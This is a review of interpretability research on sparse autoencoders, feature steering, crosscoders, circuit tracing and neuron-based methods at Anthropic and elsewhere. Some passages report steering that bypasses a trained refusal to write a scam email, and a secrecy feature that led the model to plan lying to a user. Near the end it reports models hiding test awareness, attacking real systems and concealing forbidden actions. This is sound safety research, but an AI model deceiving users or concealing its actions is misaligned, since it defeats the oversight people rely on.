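To steer the model, the team splits the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part that the reconstruction misses. At every token, they set one feature to a chosen value, recompute the reconstruction, add the missing part back unchanged, and run the rest of the model. The chosen value is usually between −10 and 10 times the feature's highest activation in the training data. At about 100 times that maximum, the model typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

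One feature responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, and it also fires on division by zero and other mistakes. When the team gave the model correct code and set the feature to 3 times its maximum, the model produced a false error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. With a small addition to the prompt, it rewrote the code correctly. The rewriting depended on the exact prompt, but the opposite effects of raising and lowering the feature are good evidence that the model uses it to represent errors.

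The model normally refused when asked to write an email requesting money. With a feature for scam emails set to 10 times its maximum, it wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000 and promised repayment with interest. Steering therefore overrode a refusal the model had learned in safety training. Anthropic notes that ordinary users cannot change features, and that people with access to a model's weights already have simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

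In another experiment, the team asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this, but by default the model claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the team set this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

Most of these settings are outside the range seen in normal use. The team suspects it needs such high values because related features usually fire together, while steering changes only one. The experiments therefore show that a feature can influence an answer, but not how much it contributes at its normal strength.

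It is also unclear how much better feature steering is than simpler methods. Researchers can make a steering vector without an autoencoder by taking the average activations on examples with a concept and subtracting the average on examples without it. The team compared the two approaches in seven cases, using only a few examples for each vector. Both worked in two cases, and only feature steering worked in the other five. But the team had picked cases where feature steering had already worked, so the comparison favors their method. They acknowledge that the simpler vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

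### Golden Gate Claude

The most famous steering result came from the bridge feature. With the feature set to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

The same week, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise someone with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reports asking the model for pet pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

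Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a role or trained it further, and called the intervention precise and "surgical". Those words fit the change to the activations better than the result, since the model mentioned the bridge in answers to most questions, including many where it was irrelevant.

### Limits and safety claims

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. With their current method, a complete search would take much more computing power than training the model did. The L1 penalty also makes the activations systematically too small, which they believe significantly harms the results. Their training data included none of the conversations between a user and an assistant that Anthropic had used to refine the model.

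More fundamentally, the team had no rigorous way to measure whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and the team could only hope that these go along with interpretability. Templeton had run into a similar problem with word embeddings.

The team found safety-related features for deception, power-seeking, secrecy, biological weapons and software backdoors. When they set the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. But they warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A wide range of training text will include many stories about betrayal, so it would be surprising if the model had no feature for deception. A feature for dangerous AI could even be active when the model explains that it is trained to be harmless. The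 team considers it more useful to study when such features fire than to show that they exist.

*EIS XIII*, an essay published the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* was released in 2024, judged the paper's results against ten predictions its author had made two weeks earlier. It praised the experiments but found that the paper fell short of expectations. The essay's author had begun to worry that "safety washing", presenting research as more useful for safety than it is, might explain the company's approach better than practical safety work does. The paper cannot settle the question of Anthropic's motives, but its authors say plainly that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety in practice.

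## Later papers and later tests of sparse features, 2024–2026

The autoencoders in "Scaling Monosemanticity" covered a single point in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they could not follow a feature from layer to layer or map how features affect one another. Templeton's later papers at Anthropic addressed both problems, while other researchers tested whether sparse features were useful in practice.

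### Crosscoders

Five months after "Scaling Monosemanticity", *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a kind of autoencoder that handles many layers together. Templeton is the second of six authors and one of four core contributors. The researchers call the results preliminary and ask readers to treat them like a lab meeting presentation.

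A feature in the residual stream often persists for many layers, so training a separate autoencoder on each layer produces many copies of it. In a hypothetical example from the report, two features persist through several layers and combine to form a third. Separate autoencoders would produce 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three.

A crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_e,l a_l + b_e)

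â_l = W_d,l f + b_d,l (for every layer l)

where a_l is the vector of activations at layer l and â_l is its reconstruction. The encoder combines all the layers into one list of feature activations, f. The decoder rebuilds every layer from that list, with a separate dictionary for each layer. A feature therefore has the same activation in all layers, but its direction can change between them. The loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all the layers, and the L1 penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its dictionary vectors.

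The team compared one crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss because it did not waste features on duplicates. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

Most features were strongest in one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions were much more stable than chance would produce but still drifted substantially. The team judged the features about as interpretable as those of ordinary autoencoders, but based this only on informal inspection.

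A crosscoder can also be trained on two models to find out how they differ, which the report calls model diffing. The early results included many features the team did not understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues published a follow-up without Templeton, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They found that features exclusive to one model tend to be more polysemantic and to fire more often than others. This is a serious problem for the method, because those are the features a comparison is supposed to reveal.

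### Circuit tracing

The 2024 report also describes preliminary experiments with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. This design became the basis of circuit tracing, a method for mapping the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The method works as follows:

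1. The team trains a cross-layer transcoder, here with 30 million features, to imitate the model's MLPs. Substituting these features for the MLP neurons gives a "replacement model".
2. For each prompt, the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns. It also includes error terms, which make up the difference between its activations and the original's but have no interpretation.
3. A program calculates how strongly the features affect one another and the output. The result is an attribution graph, from which the program removes the parts that contribute little.
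4. Researchers group features with related meanings by hand, which makes the graph small enough to read.

The team's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step. The Kobe Bryant experiment in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had identified the features that mattered to a similar answer but had not mapped the connections between them.

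Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team checked it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. The team then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, so the swap is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

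Some of these checks are stronger than others. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

The team estimates that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The team found that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with it, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

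Templeton is 13th of the paper's 27 authors and is not marked as a lead or core contributor. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail. The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method independently in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which lists the same 27 authors for *Circuit Tracing*, with Emmanuel Ameisen first and Templeton again 13th.

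These papers from March 2025 are Templeton's latest known new research. "Scaling Monosemanticity" appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 as a reissue of the 2024 text, with no new results. Templeton is not an author of some of the team's later papers, but this does not show that Templeton has left Anthropic or changed jobs.

### Tests against simpler methods

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were especially interested in prompts unlike those used to train the detector.

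The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labeled examples. The team compared such probes with classifiers that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features. The feature-based classifiers did worse on unfamiliar prompts, although relying on a few relevant features might have helped if the features stood for real concepts. The team concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute, and it gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

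Researchers disagreed about what the result meant. In an online exchange, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that even a perfect set of features might not help such a classifier handle new kinds of prompts better. If so, the experiment tested an assumption about classifiers more than it tested the quality of the features.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a gap this large suggests the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. He also said the decision rested on more than one experiment. Autoencoders had failed at several other tasks, such as making a model forget information. They also missed some concepts entirely, and some of their features often failed to fire when they should.

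However, a linear probe needs labeled examples of what it is meant to detect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems that nobody has thought to look for, and Nanda agreed that most of the interesting uses of autoencoders are in discovery.

A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), reached a similar result. Sparse autoencoders occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. They at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple alternatives did about as well. The researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong method for comparison.

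These studies test whether the features are useful, not whether they are correct. Correctness is hard to check in a real language model because nobody has a list of its true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data built from known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The dictionaries in "Scaling Monosemanticity" explained a similar share. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but explaining that much of the variance is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

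Sparse features also had successes, though some became less impressive on closer examination. In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which researchers investigated a model deliberately given a hidden objective. The game showed that features can help an investigator, but not that they are necessary. Sparse autoencoders initially looked like the best tool for part of the work, but Marks, who helped run the game, later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, also worked well. Marks concluded that researchers can understand training data without interpretability tools more easily than they had realized.

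Marks gives another example from earlier work, in which a classifier for short biographies relied on gender as a misleading cue. Researchers removed the cue by switching off features related to gender, and they didn't need labeled examples that isolated gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks takes this to mean that the task was easier than expected, but still thinks features could help where no such shortcut exists.

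By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, a change that Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team still looks inside models, but it now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measures its progress with experiments. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested.

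### A return to neurons

Other researchers questioned whether autoencoders were necessary. Bricken and colleagues had turned to them in 2023 because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

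In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata also attributed the polysemantic neurons in the image network Inception v1 to flaws in the network's design rather than to superposition, the standard explanation. After ordinary improvements to that design, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

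Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the median score of 0 for neurons in "Towards Monosemanticity", where the rater looked at the whole range of activations in a much smaller model.

A companion study at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some groups of its neurons, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

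These results came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also points out that Goodfire's test left out one group of neurons, which is active on every token. Including that group raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%. An explanation that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons is not readable, even if most of them are readable one at a time.

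Anthropic published its own study of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), on November 23, 2026. The paper examines what a neuron contributes, whereas earlier work had mostly examined which inputs make a neuron fire. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It appears polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it contributes the name "John".

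Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This weakens one of the main reasons for abandoning neurons, since a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still do a single job. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, unlike the drifting feature directions in the 2024 crosscoder report.

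The 1% figure does not measure how often neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It also does not test whether a single concept is spread over many neurons, which is the other half of the superposition hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually are spread over many neurons. They generally had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

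It also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool used to interpret the vectors. The lens estimates what concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages measurements from many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons did reasonably well in practical tests without any extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Sparse autoencoders now have to outperform neurons, which require no dictionary, as well as the linear probes that had beaten them in 2025.

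### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic was still working on sparse autoencoders in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* presented a new variant and called the method "a valuable tool". But the company was also developing ways to translate activations directly into text.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system learns by reducing reconstruction error, but its intermediate code is ordinary language, so nobody has to label the features afterwards. The training does not directly reward truthful explanations, so the team checked its findings with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6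 before its release, auditors used the system to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact, and Templeton's papers at Anthropic had served that goal. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well.

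Jack Lindsey also gives reasons based on how the models behave. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing internally when it did so. Anthropic already uses monitors based on the new translation tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.
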